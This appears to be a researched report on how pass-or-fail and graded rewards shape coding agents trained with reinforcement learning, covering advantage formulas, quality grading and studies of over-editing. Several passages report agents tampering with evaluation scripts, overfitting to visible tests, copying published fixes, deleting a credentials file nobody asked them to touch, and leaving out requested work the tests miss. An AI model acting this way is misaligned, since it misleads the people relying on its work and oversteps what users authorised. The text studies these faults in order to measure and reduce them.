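# Pass-or-fail and graded rewards in reinforcement learning for coding agents

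## How coding agents are trained and scored

A coding agent is a large language model that works on a software project through tools. It opens files, edits them, runs commands in a terminal and reads the output before it takes the next step. Its harness consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that connect the model to the project. Developers usually train the model first to imitate recorded solutions, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself. A grader, which may be a program or another model, gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely.

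For coding tasks the grader is usually a test suite, and the reward is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this binary reward the standard recipe for training software engineering agents. It is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it reflects only what the tests measure. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an example from an evaluation of trained models. Changing one line would fix an off-by-one error in a function, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation and type conversion that the task did not call for. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass the same five tests, so they would receive the same binary reward. Developers have therefore begun to use graded rewards, which have more than two levels.

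### One task from start to finish

Most training tasks start from a change that a developer made to real software. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes one way to build them. The team collects pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes into a project) and the issues they address, which are bug reports or feature requests. It restores the repository to the commit just before the change and uses the issue text as the assignment. If the issue has too little detail, a language model writes a fuller one from the developer's patch and is told to leave out details that would reveal the solution. The team also removes all later commits from the project's history so that an agent can't look up the published fix and copy it. Copying the fix would be reward hacking, which means earning the reward by exploiting the environment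 or the grader instead of doing the intended task.

Each task comes with two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the agent's change, which shows that the bug is gone or the feature works. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and must still pass afterwards, so they catch changes that break existing behavior. Before a task with a reference patch enters training, the Xiaomi team runs both kinds of test with and without the patch and requires the same outcomes in eight reruns. Otherwise, a test that passes inconsistently would make rewards random.

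*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the issue text and three tools, which let it run shell commands, view and edit files, and submit its work. Each turn consists of some reasoning, a tool call and the tool's output, and the agent may take up to 150 turns and 90 minutes. A complete attempt, from prompt to submission, is called a rollout. At the end, the harness records the differences between the original repository and the agent's final version as a patch. The grader applies the patch to the original repository in an isolated container and runs the tests. The agent never sees the fail-to-pass tests while it works, although it can often find and run existing tests that belong to the pass-to-pass set.

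For a task with m required tests, let oₜ be 1 if test t passes on the patched code and 0 if it fails. The binary reward is the product of all the outcomes:

R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

A single failed test makes the product zero. A patch that passes 199 of 200 tests therefore earns the same as an empty one.

### Two recipes from 2026

Song and colleagues use this reward, with one addition, to train two open models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters. Early in training, about 20% of rollouts ran out of turns or tokens before the agent submitted anything, and all of these earned 0. When the team tested the unfinished work, 24.3% of it solved the issue. The agent had mostly kept writing and rerunning its own tests when it could have stopped. The harness now submits whatever is in the repository when the budget runs out, and the grader multiplies the reward by 0.5. This creates a third reward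 level, but it depends on when the agent stopped, and every passing patch submitted in time still earns 1. If a container fails to start, the algorithm ignores the rollout so that the model is not penalized for a hardware fault. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues, the 32-billion-parameter model's resolve rate (the share of tasks on which the patch passes the benchmark's tests) rose from 57.8% after imitation to 61.4% after reinforcement learning.

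In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the second recipe to train two much smaller models. (Muon is an optimiser, the rule that converts errors into changes to the model's weights.) Their outcome reward is again 1 if the patch passes all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests and 0 otherwise, but they add two penalties for individual turns. An invalid tool call or an execution error carries a penalty of 0.5. A long response carries a penalty of up to 0.5 once it exceeds 2,048 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. The team limits the combined penalty to 0.25 per turn and adds it to the learning signal for that turn alone. These penalties discourage clumsy and long-winded work, but they do not measure the finished patch, so a large patch written in many short turns is not penalised for its size.

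Practice was less settled in 2025. *DeepSWE* (Together AI, 2025), the recipe that produced the model DeepSWE-Preview, gave a patch a reward of 1 if it passed a selected sample of both kinds of test within five minutes and 0 otherwise. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) ran no tests and instead rewarded textual similarity to the developer's own patch on a scale from 0 to 1, with −1 for malformed output. Tests have since become the usual basis for rewards. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends test execution as the primary reward for resolving issues wherever a repository has tests, with other signals in a supporting role.

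### From the reward to the update

A reward on its own does not tell the algorithm how much to learn from a rollout. A pass on a task that the model always solves is hardly news, whereas a pass on a task that it nearly always fails is worth reinforcing. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of these teams use in some variant, deals with this by comparison. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm measures each rollout against its group. The result is the advantage, which in its standard form, as given in *ProbePO* (2026), is

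Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the group's standard deviation. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens that the model wrote in that rollout, and if it is negative, it lowers them. Tool output does not count, because the model did not write it.

Suppose two of the four rollouts in a group pass. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +1 and each failing one −1. If one passing patch changes a single line and the other changes sixty, the algorithm still assigns +1 to every token of both rollouts, including the tokens that make up the unnecessary lines. How much a long rollout counts relative to a short one depends on how the algorithm averages over tokens, but the formula does not account for the quality of the patch. Dong,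 Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, noting that a model trained this way receives no signal in favour of clean, targeted changes over unnecessary ones. If all four rollouts pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Teams vary the formula. Dong and colleagues omit the division by σ. Song and colleagues also omit it and compare each rollout with the mean of only the *other* rollouts, which would give +0.67 and −0.67 in the example. Ruan and colleagues run one rollout per issue and compare it with statistics gathered on the same task, so their advantage is not group-relative. None of these changes distinguishes one passing patch from another.

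### Graded rewards

A finer reward can grade correctness, size or quality, and each choice brings out a different distinction.

| Kind of reward | What the grader computes | What it distinguishes that a binary reward does not |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for tests | The share of tests passed, sometimes with separate weights for the two kinds | A patch that nearly works from one that achieves nothing |
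| Penalty on size or cost | A deduction for code changed or tokens written | A short solution from a long one |
| Measured code quality | A formula applied to the code, for example for added branches and nesting | A simple passing patch from a convoluted one |
| Rubric scores by a model | A list of written criteria, often weighted, that a model checks one by one | Qualities without a formula, such as fit with the project's conventions |
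| Comparison within a group | A model's ranking of the passing rollouts on one task | The better of two passing solutions, without an absolute scale |

The simplest form of partial credit is the pass-rate reward, (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₘ) / m. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) combines three weighted terms: a bonus for passing the full suite, the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and the share of pass-to-pass tests that still do. All three terms reach their maximum once every test passes, so partial credit helps rank failures but does not help with the sixty-line patch. Its value for correctness is also in doubt, since *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found faster early learning but no higher final performance.

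Some rewards penalize large patches even when they pass the tests. *BoostAPR* (2026) scores a patch by whether it applies cleanly and by its test pass rate, then subtracts an amount that grows with the size of the edit, up to a fixed cap. These scores are used to train two reward models, which then guide the agent's training. Without the cap, a correct patch that has to be large could score below a small one that fails. Penalties can also apply to token use. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a deduction for successful rollouts that generate many more tokens than other successful rollouts on the same task. The deduction applies only in groups where enough rollouts pass, so that the model can still explore hard tasks at length.

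Zhu and colleagues use two measures of quality that are more precise than size. They inserted the bugs into working functions themselves, so they know the smallest possible repair. The first measure, excess edit distance, takes the distance from the buggy code to the model's version and subtracts the distance from the buggy code to the smallest repair. It is counted in tokens and scaled by the length of the code. The second, added cognitive complexity, scores the extra branching and nesting that a reader has to follow. For a real GitHub issue, nobody knows the smallest repair, and the developer's patch is only an approximation of it.

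Rubrics can score properties that no formula captures. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) defines a rubric as a weighted checklist of criteria, written in ordinary language, that a correct patch should satisfy. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent explores the repository and then writes the criteria, which have weights from 1 to 3. A judge model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the scores are used to verify finished patches. The Xiaomi team uses rubrics in training. For a subset of tasks that the model already solves often, it multiplies the binary test reward by two rubric scores, one for the solution and one for the agent's behaviour. The tests therefore act as a gate, meaning that a patch that fails them gets no reward, however tidy it is. A reward that can differ between two passing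 patches, as this one can, is called a quality-graded reward.

Comparing rollouts within a group requires no fixed standard. Dong and colleagues give a grader model all the rollouts on a task in a shared workspace, where it can read the code and run its own checks. It ranks the passing rollouts by five criteria: the approach, how precise the implementation is, how minimal the changes are, side effects, and consistency with the rest of the code. The algorithm then moves credit from lower-ranked passing rollouts to higher-ranked ones, while failed rollouts keep their negative advantages.

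### Two meanings of scope

Judging whether an agent's work is minimal and what counts as a side effect requires some idea of what the user asked for. The requested scope of a task is the user's request plus the changes strictly needed to deliver it. An agent can exceed this scope in its patch or in what it does on the machine while it works.

An agent over-edits when its patch changes more code than the task requires. One common form is defensive code, meaning guards, fallbacks and exception handlers for cases that the task does not raise. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) measures patch scope by dividing the numbers of files, lines and callable units (such as functions) that the agent changed by the same counts for the developer's patch. An agent that modifies four files where the developer modified two has a file ratio of two. A high ratio suggests over-editing but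 does not prove it, because the developer's patch may not be the only reasonable one.

Whether an agent's action on the machine is acceptable depends on whether the user permitted it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four agent products to tidy up a directory of five files, two of which were rubbish. A third, named .env.old, held the only copy of the credentials for a live system, and three of the four agents deleted it. They define an action as overeager if the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a location marked as sensitive. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets the limit at the user's "effective mandate", the scope of action that a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. Its examples of unrequested side effects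 include upgraded dependencies, altered build configuration and deleted files.

The two meanings overlap. An unrequested dependency upgrade usually changes a file in the repository and so appears in the patch, but a deletion elsewhere on the machine does not. In a recipe like that of *SWE-Master*, the tests run on the patch alone, applied to the original repository, so damage outside the patch does not affect the reward. Qu and colleagues note that a run that destroys credentials can likewise pass a benchmark in full. Partial credit and measures of the patch also miss this. Xiaomi's behaviour score and the group comparison of Dong and colleagues use the full record of the rollout, so they could register such damage if their criteria covered it. However, the side effects that Dong and colleagues list concern the behaviour of the existing code.

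## What the mathematics of a pass-or-fail reward predicts

Group-relative training uses only the differences between rewards, so part of what an agent can learn from passing or failing tests follows from the formulas alone. Other predictions depend on facts about agents and test suites that must be measured, such as how often an extra guard helps a patch pass.

### The same advantage for every passing patch

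Let p be the share of rollouts in a group that pass. With a binary reward, the group's mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the standard advantage takes only two values:

A(pass) = √((1 − p) / p)

A(fail) = −√(p / (1 − p))

When rewards are normalized by the group's mean and standard deviation, the advantages of passing and failing rollouts depend only on the group's pass rate, not on the content of the patch. In a group of eight rollouts, a lone pass gets +2.65, each of four passes gets +1, and each of seven passes gets +0.38.

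Small groups also distort these values. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that groups underestimate the advantage of a correct response on hard tasks, compared with the value based on the model's true chance of passing. If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, the formula gives a pass an advantage of 4.36, but a pass in a group of eight can get at most 2.65.

All steps within a rollout also receive the same advantage. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which describes this kind of training for agents that write code and operate a graphical interface, notes that a successful repair supplies supervision for the whole sequence of steps that produced it. In a hundred-turn rollout, the edit that fixed the bug gets the same credit as an unnecessary rerun of the tests.

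### Silent groups

A silent group is one whose rollouts all receive the same reward. If each rollout passes independently with probability q, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability

q^G + (1 − q)^G

The first term is the chance that all the rollouts in a group pass, and the second is the chance that they all fail. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calculates that for G = 8, all rollouts get the same reward in 43% of groups at q = 0.1 and in 66% at q = 0.05. At q = 0.5, this happens in less than 1% of groups. The formula is symmetric, so it also gives 43% at q = 0.9 and 66% at q = 0.95. Groups of 16 reduce the two figures to 19% and 44% but require twice as many rollouts.

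Mehta and colleagues leave silent groups in the batch, where they contribute nothing to the update. The sampler in *MiMo-V2.6* filters them out so that every group in the batch produces an update. Both approaches spend compute on generating rollouts that don't train the model.

Partial credit for passing some of the tests can create reward differences in a group where every attempt fails, but separating attempts that all pass requires a measure of quality. As an agent improves, the groups whose attempts all get the same pass-or-fail reward shift from all-fail to all-pass, so partial credit becomes less useful.

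### The argument for defensive habits

Some programmers suspect that test-based rewards cause the defensive code they find in model-written patches. A post on the forum LessWrong, *beware llms pathological guardrailing*, illustrates the argument with a function that fetches a number from a database. The model wraps the query in an exception handler that logs a warning and returns 0 if the query fails. A test that would have crashed may now pass, but the calling code can no longer tell a stored zero from a lost connection. If the number is the price of an item in a shop, the shop could lose money.

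A small model makes the argument precise. Suppose the agent adds a guard with probability g. Its patch passes with probability q without the guard and q + ε with it. If a single adjustable number (a logit) controls the choice, the expected update to that number is proportional to

g(1 − g)ε

Training makes the guard more common whenever ε is positive, however small. The guard also takes up reviewers' time and makes the code harder to maintain, but a binary reward deducts nothing for this. If the reward deducted an amount c for each guard, the expected update would be proportional to g(1 − g)(ε − c), and guards would become rarer once c exceeded ε.

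A tiny ε could be undetectable in a single group because of noise, but averaging over a large batch reduces that noise. *MiMo-V2.6* describes updates based on about 25,000 rollouts. If half of them used a guard and about half of all patches passed, the standard error of the difference in pass rates would be about 0.6 percentage points, so a gain of two points would be clearly detectable in one update.

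The second part of the argument is that, on average, training neither reinforces nor penalises a habit that has no influence on the outcome. The algorithm reinforces whatever the agent did in a successful rollout, but the same habit also appears in failing rollouts, where the algorithm penalises it, and the two effects cancel.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, prove a general version of this. They define a silent fork as a turn at which some of the agent's possible next actions are proportionate to the task and others are not, although all of them lead to the same outcome. (A silent fork is a property of one turn, whereas a silent group is a property of several rollouts.) Suppose the requested test has just passed. The agent can submit its patch or run the test again, and it succeeds in both cases. The contribution of that turn to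 the expected update is the sum, over all possible actions a, of

∇π(a) × Q(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the model chooses action a, ∇π(a) is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise that probability, and Q(a) is the expected reward after the action. At a silent fork Q is the same for every action, so it can be taken outside the sum. The probabilities always add up to 1, which means that their changes add up to zero, and the whole contribution vanishes. The reward neither strengthens the redundant test run nor removes it.

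A pass-or-fail reward can still entrench a style that the model learned earlier, even if that style never helps a patch pass. This can happen when some of the model's other options fail. Suppose a model with one logit per option writes a concise passing patch 20% of the time, a defensive passing patch 40% of the time and a failing patch 40% of the time. The expected reward is 0.6. The standard policy-gradient formula changes each option's logit in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and 0.6. That gives +0.08 for the concise patch, +0.16 for the defensive one and −0.24 for the failure. Both passing patches earn 1, but the defensive one gains twice as much because the model already writes it twice as often. A real network shares its parameters among all options, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

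### Testing the argument

The first part of the argument depends on the sign of ε, and extra code can either raise or lower the chance of passing. Many projects have tests that check that bad input causes an error. A handler that swallows the error makes these tests fail, and the reward falls to zero. If, out of a hundred patches, a type of guard makes three pass that would have failed and four fail that would have passed, ε is −0.01 and training discourages the guard. Training on a project that tests its error handling thoroughly would therefore teach an agent not to add such guards, while training on one that tests only normal use might encourage them.

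There is little direct evidence on ε. Luo and colleagues provide the closest, but their "over-defense" refers to actions during the rollout, such as rerunning a test that has already passed or running tests outside the requested scope, rather than guards in the patch. They built 368 tasks from 34 Python and Go repositories and wrote a checker that replays an agent's commands and marks the superfluous ones. During reinforcement learning of a 4-billion-parameter model, 97.8% of over-defensive rollouts passed, compared with 96.5% of the others. At 316 of the 317 forks where a successful rollout first took a superfluous action, neither that action nor the alternative changed the repository, so there was no difference for the tests to detect.

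Luo and colleagues conclude that an outcome reward never favours over-defence. Their figures support this for redundant checking but do not settle it for defensive code, which, unlike redundant checking, changes the repository. With pass rates this close to 100%, a guard could raise them only slightly.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, reviewed an agent's rollouts for suspicious behaviour. The agent resolved 60.0% of its training tasks overall. Rollouts in which it overfitted to visible tests, which made up 30% of the total, succeeded 51.6% of the time, and those in which it tampered with the evaluation scripts succeeded 41.5% of the time. Rollouts in which it retrieved a finished solution succeeded 72.3% of the time. Behaviour that seems aimed at passing the tests therefore does not necessarily pass them. However, these are correlations across all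 tasks, and the agent may have turned to dubious methods mainly when a task was hard. GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, so the relevant ε could still be positive.

The same mathematics also predicts the opposite fault, in which the agent leaves out requested work that the tests don't cover. If the issue asks for a feature, an error message and an update to the documentation, but the tests cover only the feature, the agent loses no reward by leaving out the other two. It may even gain, since the extra work uses up turns and can break something. *The Verification Horizon* makes the general point that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent". Luo and colleagues find the same fault in their setting, where submitting a patch without a check that the user required can also leave the outcome unchanged, in which case the expected update is again zero.

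A binary reward therefore doesn't generally push agents towards larger patches. It favours extra code when that code helps to pass tests, gives no incentive to finish work that the tests don't cover, and leaves other habits mostly as earlier training shaped them. Measuring over-editing in a trained agent is not enough to show that the reward caused it.

### One group of eight rollouts

Quality grading changes these incentives, but by how much depends on the rest of the group. Suppose that a grader multiplies the binary reward by a quality score, 1.0 for a concise patch and 0.6 for a defensive one. A group contains two concise passes, two defensive passes and four failures. The binary reward gives both kinds of pass an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. With quality scores, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.6, 0.6 and four zeros. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation about 0.42, so the advantages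 are

concise pass: (1 − 0.4) / 0.42 ≈ +1.41

defensive pass: (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.42 ≈ +0.47

failure: (0 − 0.4) / 0.42 ≈ −0.94

The defensive patches still have a positive advantage. Training continues to make them more likely, only with about half the force. The picture changes as more of the group passes:

| Concise passes, defensive passes, failures | Reward | Advantage of a concise pass | Advantage of a defensive pass | Advantage of a failure |
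|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4 | Binary | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2, 2, 4 | With quality scores | +1.41 | +0.47 | −0.94 |
| 3, 3, 2 | Binary | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 3, 3, 2 | With quality scores | +1.03 | 0 | −1.55 |
| 4, 4, 0 | Binary | 0 | 0 | none in group |
| 4, 4, 0 | With quality scores | +1.00 | −1.00 | none in group |

With six passes out of eight, the defensive patch's reward equals the group mean, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. When all eight pass, the defensive patches have the lowest reward in the group, and training discourages them as strongly as the binary reward discouraged failures in the first row. Dong and colleagues state that, in general, a passing patch gets a negative advantage whenever its quality score is below the group's mean reward.

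Quality grading therefore has the most effect on tasks that the agent already solves. On a hard task, a clumsy solution is better than most of what the agent produces, so training still reinforces it. *MiMo-V2.6* applies its multiplied rubric scores to tasks with high pass rates, which fits this result. The grading method must also work when most or all rollouts pass. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) compares the two methods used for Xiaomi's models and notes that rubric scores can create differences in a group where every rollout passes, whereas redistributing credit between rollouts works only in groups with mixed outcomes.

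The strong effect in the last row comes partly from dividing by the standard deviation. If the quality scores had been 1.00 and 0.99, the advantages would still have been +1 and −1. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists this amplification of small differences among the distortions that GRPO introduces, and attributes it to the normalisation rather than to verifiable rewards themselves. A grader's random error of one point in a hundred can therefore affect the model as much as a real difference in quality. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, scores of 1.0 and 0.6 in the all-pass group give advantages of +0.2 and −0.2, and scores of 1.00 and 0.99 give +0.005 and −0.005.

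Dong and colleagues omit the division and also avoid discounting the reward directly. In the first group of the table, subtracting the mean from binary rewards gives +0.5 for every pass and −0.5 for every failure. Discounting the rewards of the defensive patches would change these values to +0.6 for a concise pass, +0.2 for a defensive one and −0.4 for a failure, so failures would be penalized less because some of the passing patches were defensive. Shrinking only the defensive patches' advantages, to +0.3, would leave the group with more negative than positive credit, and a training run with that rule became unstable. Their own method keeps the total credit of the passing patches fixed and never gives a passing patch a negative advantage. With the same scores, it gives +0.625 for a concise pass, +0.375 for a defensive one and −0.5 for a failure.

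### Long responses and long patches

GRPO has a known bias towards length, and it is tempting to blame that for bloated patches. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace the bias to the way the original algorithm averages over tokens. It divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens in the response, so a single token has the weight

Aᵢ / |oᵢ|

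where |oᵢ| is the length of response i. Compare responses of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. If both are correct and have an advantage of +1, each token of the short response gets four times the reinforcement, and the model drifts towards brief correct answers. If both are wrong, each token of the long response gets only a quarter of the penalty, and the model drifts towards long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues propose a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division by length along with the division by the standard deviation. In their experiments on mathematics problems it stopped incorrect responses from growing longer and longer.

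DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026), so tokens in long and short responses have the same weight. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias matters little in GRPO, because positive and negative contributions roughly balance. It matters much more in another variant, GSPO, where positive contributions can dominate and responses tend to become shorter and shorter.

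These predictions apply to the whole response, which for a coding agent means everything the model writes during the rollout, including its reasoning and commands. Rollouts in *MiMo-V2.6* average roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. A sixty-line patch, at about ten tokens a line, is about 600 tokens, or half a percent of such a rollout, so halving the patch would barely change the length of the response. An agent that adds a guard instead of looking for the cause of an error may write a longer patch in a shorter response.

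A model that learns to reason at length might also learn to write more verbose code. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, Kadam (2026) mentions GRPO's bias as a plausible contributor to verbose code, but knows of no study that has directly measured whether verbose reasoning leads to it.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

Once a reward has a component for quality, it matters how the grader combines it with the tests. Let C be the test score, Q a quality score between 0 and 1, and λ the weight on quality. The simplest combination is a sum:

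R = C + λQ

If the reward adds a quality score to the test score, the agent can make up for failing tests with good style. Suppose the reward is C + λQ, where C is the share of tests passed, Q is the quality score and λ is 0.5. A tidy patch that passes 80% of the tests and has a quality score of 1 earns 1.3, while a patch that passes every test but has a quality score of 0.4 earns only 1.2.

With a binary C and a λ below 1, a failing patch can no longer outrank a passing one. But when every rollout in a group fails, the test scores are all zero and the rewards differ only by style. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes the advantages from style as large as those between passing and failing. For an agent that solves 10% of its tasks, every rollout fails in 43% of groups of eight. If Q rewards small changes, an empty patch scores highest in such a group. Similarly, Kadam reports that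 training against a single automated quality signal has led models to emit trivial code.

A product, R = C × Q, removes the problem when C is binary, because every patch in an all-fail group then scores zero and the group provides no learning signal. A gate that adds λQ only for patches that pass the required tests has the same effect. The gate need not cover every test. Mehta and colleagues, for example, give partial credit for new behaviour only if all the pass-to-pass tests still pass, so a patch cannot earn credit for new features if it breaks existing ones.

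Multiplying the pass-or-fail result by a quality score has a weakness if the quality score is also all-or-nothing. Luo and colleagues trained their model with a reward of 1 for a rollout that passed and contained no disproportionate action, and 0 for any other. If the agent acts proportionately at each fork with probability 0.8, it gets through ten forks without a lapse about 11% of the time, and by the silent-group formula 40% of groups of eight would be silent. With twenty forks, it succeeds about 1% of the time and 91% of groups would be silent. In the actual run, on tasks whose instructions did not say how much checking to do, 71% of groups were silent, and after 12 rounds the agent over-defended as much as before. A quality score with many levels makes identical rewards much less likely.

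Even a well-graded product, which gives a failing patch no credit, lets an agent accept a higher risk of failure for the chance of a better score. Suppose the agent can write a defensive patch that is certain to pass and scores 0.6, or attempt a concise one that passes with probability r and scores 1 if it does. The concise attempt has the higher expected reward whenever r is above 0.6, so training could favour it even if it fails more than a third of the time. Under the redistribution rule of Dong and colleagues, with the advantages from the example above and the rest of the group held fixed, the attempt is favoured only if r exceeds 0.78. Raising the defensive patch's score to 0.9 in the simple product would raise the threshold to 0.9, but also weaken the pressure against defensive code. A binary reward never favours the attempt, because a certain pass already earns the maximum.

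## Observed extra edits and unrequested actions

How much unrequested work coding agents do has to be measured, because it cannot be derived from the mathematics of the reward. The simplest way is to compare the number of lines in an agent's patch with the number in the developer's patch for the same issue.

### Patch size

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared developers' patches with those of 28 systems from the November 2025 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. For every system patch that resolved its issue, they divided the number of added and deleted lines by the number in the developer's patch, then averaged the ratios for each system. By this measure, all 28 systems changed more lines than the developers, by a median of 122%. The systems' patches also had higher cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code, by a median of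 44%.

Some of the extra lines come from tests and bug-reproduction scripts that agents leave in the patch. One entry, built on the model GLM 4.6, changed 15,143% more lines than the developers, and 320 of its 341 resolved patches contained such tests or scripts. The four systems that changed over 1,000% more lines than the developers are all among the five with the most such patches. But these files don't explain the typical result, since the median system had only seven patches that contained them. An entry called Trae had none and still changed 98% more lines than the developers.

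Averaging ratios also gives small fixes a lot of weight. Suppose a developer changes 1 line for one issue and 99 for another, while an agent changes 5 and 95. Both change 100 lines in total, but the ratios of the agent's lines to the developer's are 5 and 0.96, which average to 2.98, an excess of 198%.

Luo and colleagues then grouped the systems by design. The average excess was 209% for systems whose prompts explicitly ask for small patches, 191% for those with no such instruction, and 50% for those with an implicit hint. The team concludes that the wording of the prompt barely matters. However, the systems also differ in their models, tools and context, and developers whose agent writes long patches have more reason to ask for short ones. Isolating the effect of the instruction requires running the same agent with and without it. Zhu and colleagues did this on single functions and found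 that asking a model to preserve existing code reduced over-editing.

Systems that revise their patches repeatedly had an average excess of 406%, compared with 96% for the others. The twelve highest-ranked systems had an excess of 223%, and the twelve lowest-ranked had 118%. Both differences are statistically significant, but a few very large patches account for much of them. The effect size for repeated revision is 0.21, which means that a random patch from a system that revises repeatedly has only about a 60% chance of being larger than a random patch from one that doesn't.

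### Reverting a patch piece by piece

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Goel, Steenhoek and Hu of Microsoft removed each piece of a patch in turn to see whether the tests still passed, because a line count does not show whether the extra lines do anything useful.

Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, starts from the record of a rollout that resolved its task. A program repeats the agent's file edits in order and notes which step wrote each line. If the result differs from the submitted patch, the researchers discard the rollout, which happened in 3.3% of cases on SWE-bench Verified. The program then splits the patch into units, each of which is either a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file or an entire new file. Rules based on file names and content sort the units into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.

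To grade a unit, the program restores the original lines for that unit alone, keeps the rest of the patch and reruns the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The unit is needed if a test now fails and unneeded if they all still pass. The main measure is

code necessity = needed code units / all code units

The researchers also use two simple rules and a language model to identify when the agent wrote the unneeded code. They label the step that last changed each unit, for example as reproducing the bug, testing a hypothesis, writing the fix or revising it.

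In a constructed example, a function called parse_date raises an error when it receives an empty string, but according to the issue it should return None. The agent adds a type check and a logging statement while it investigates, then writes the fix and renames a local variable. The test fails if the fix is removed, but it still passes if any one of the other three units is removed. Only one of the four units is needed, so the necessity is 0.25. Two of the unneeded units came from the investigation and one from the final revision.

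Developers' patches also contain code that no test checks, so the researchers grade those in the same way. They analysed 7,660 resolved rollouts by 18 models from four providers, all running in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. Of these, 6,728 come from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks in five programming languages. (It is not the training recipe of the same name.)

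### Most of the extra lines are tests

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, close to what Luo and colleagues found. This ratio includes the agent's tests but not the developer's, which the benchmark stores separately. Outside test files the ratio was only 1.09, and for code units alone it was 0.86.

Goel and colleagues define extra edits as unneeded units plus all edits to tests, which their method can't grade. Tests make up 61% of these extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%. Many of the tests are useful. When the researchers inserted 1,962 small bugs into patched code, the agents' added tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. Tests that agents had added or strengthened caught 23% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.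 A reviewer might still object to unrequested tests, but they are a different problem from a needlessly complicated fix.

For code, the agents did slightly better than the developers, with an average code necessity of 0.887 compared with 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and four showed no significant difference. The other three, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, left significantly more.

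An average necessity of 0.887 means that, on average, 11% of the code units in an agent's patch are unneeded. This average gives every patch the same weight. Many patches, including half of the developers', contain a single code unit, which always counts as needed because removing it brings back the original bug. If every code unit has the same weight instead, about 26% of the agents' units are unneeded, which is still lower than the developers' 33%.

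### What the unneeded code does

Code that no test requires may still do what the user wanted. To check this, Goel and colleagues had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They gave the model the issue and the unit's lines, but not the tests or the developer's patch. They then ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the unit, and on the developer's version.

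Of the 3,559 unneeded units checked this way, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an exception on inputs similar to those in the tests. The other 11%, which were inert guards and duplicate checks, had no detectable effect. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, put the share that changed behaviour at 81% on a sample that both models judged, compared with the first model's 89%.

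The developer's version shows which of these changes were probably wanted. In 36% of the checked units, the developer's code behaved like the agent's full patch, so the agent had added something useful that the tests missed. In 45%, it behaved like the patch *without* the unit, which suggests that nobody had asked for the change. That 45% is about one in ten of all the code units the agents wrote. For the rest, the unit had no effect or the comparison was inconclusive.

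The researchers use these results for a stricter check. A unit now counts as needed if the tests fail without it or if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. This reverses the comparison with developers:

| When a code unit counts as needed | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour as the developer's patch does | 0.925 | 0.970 |
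| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

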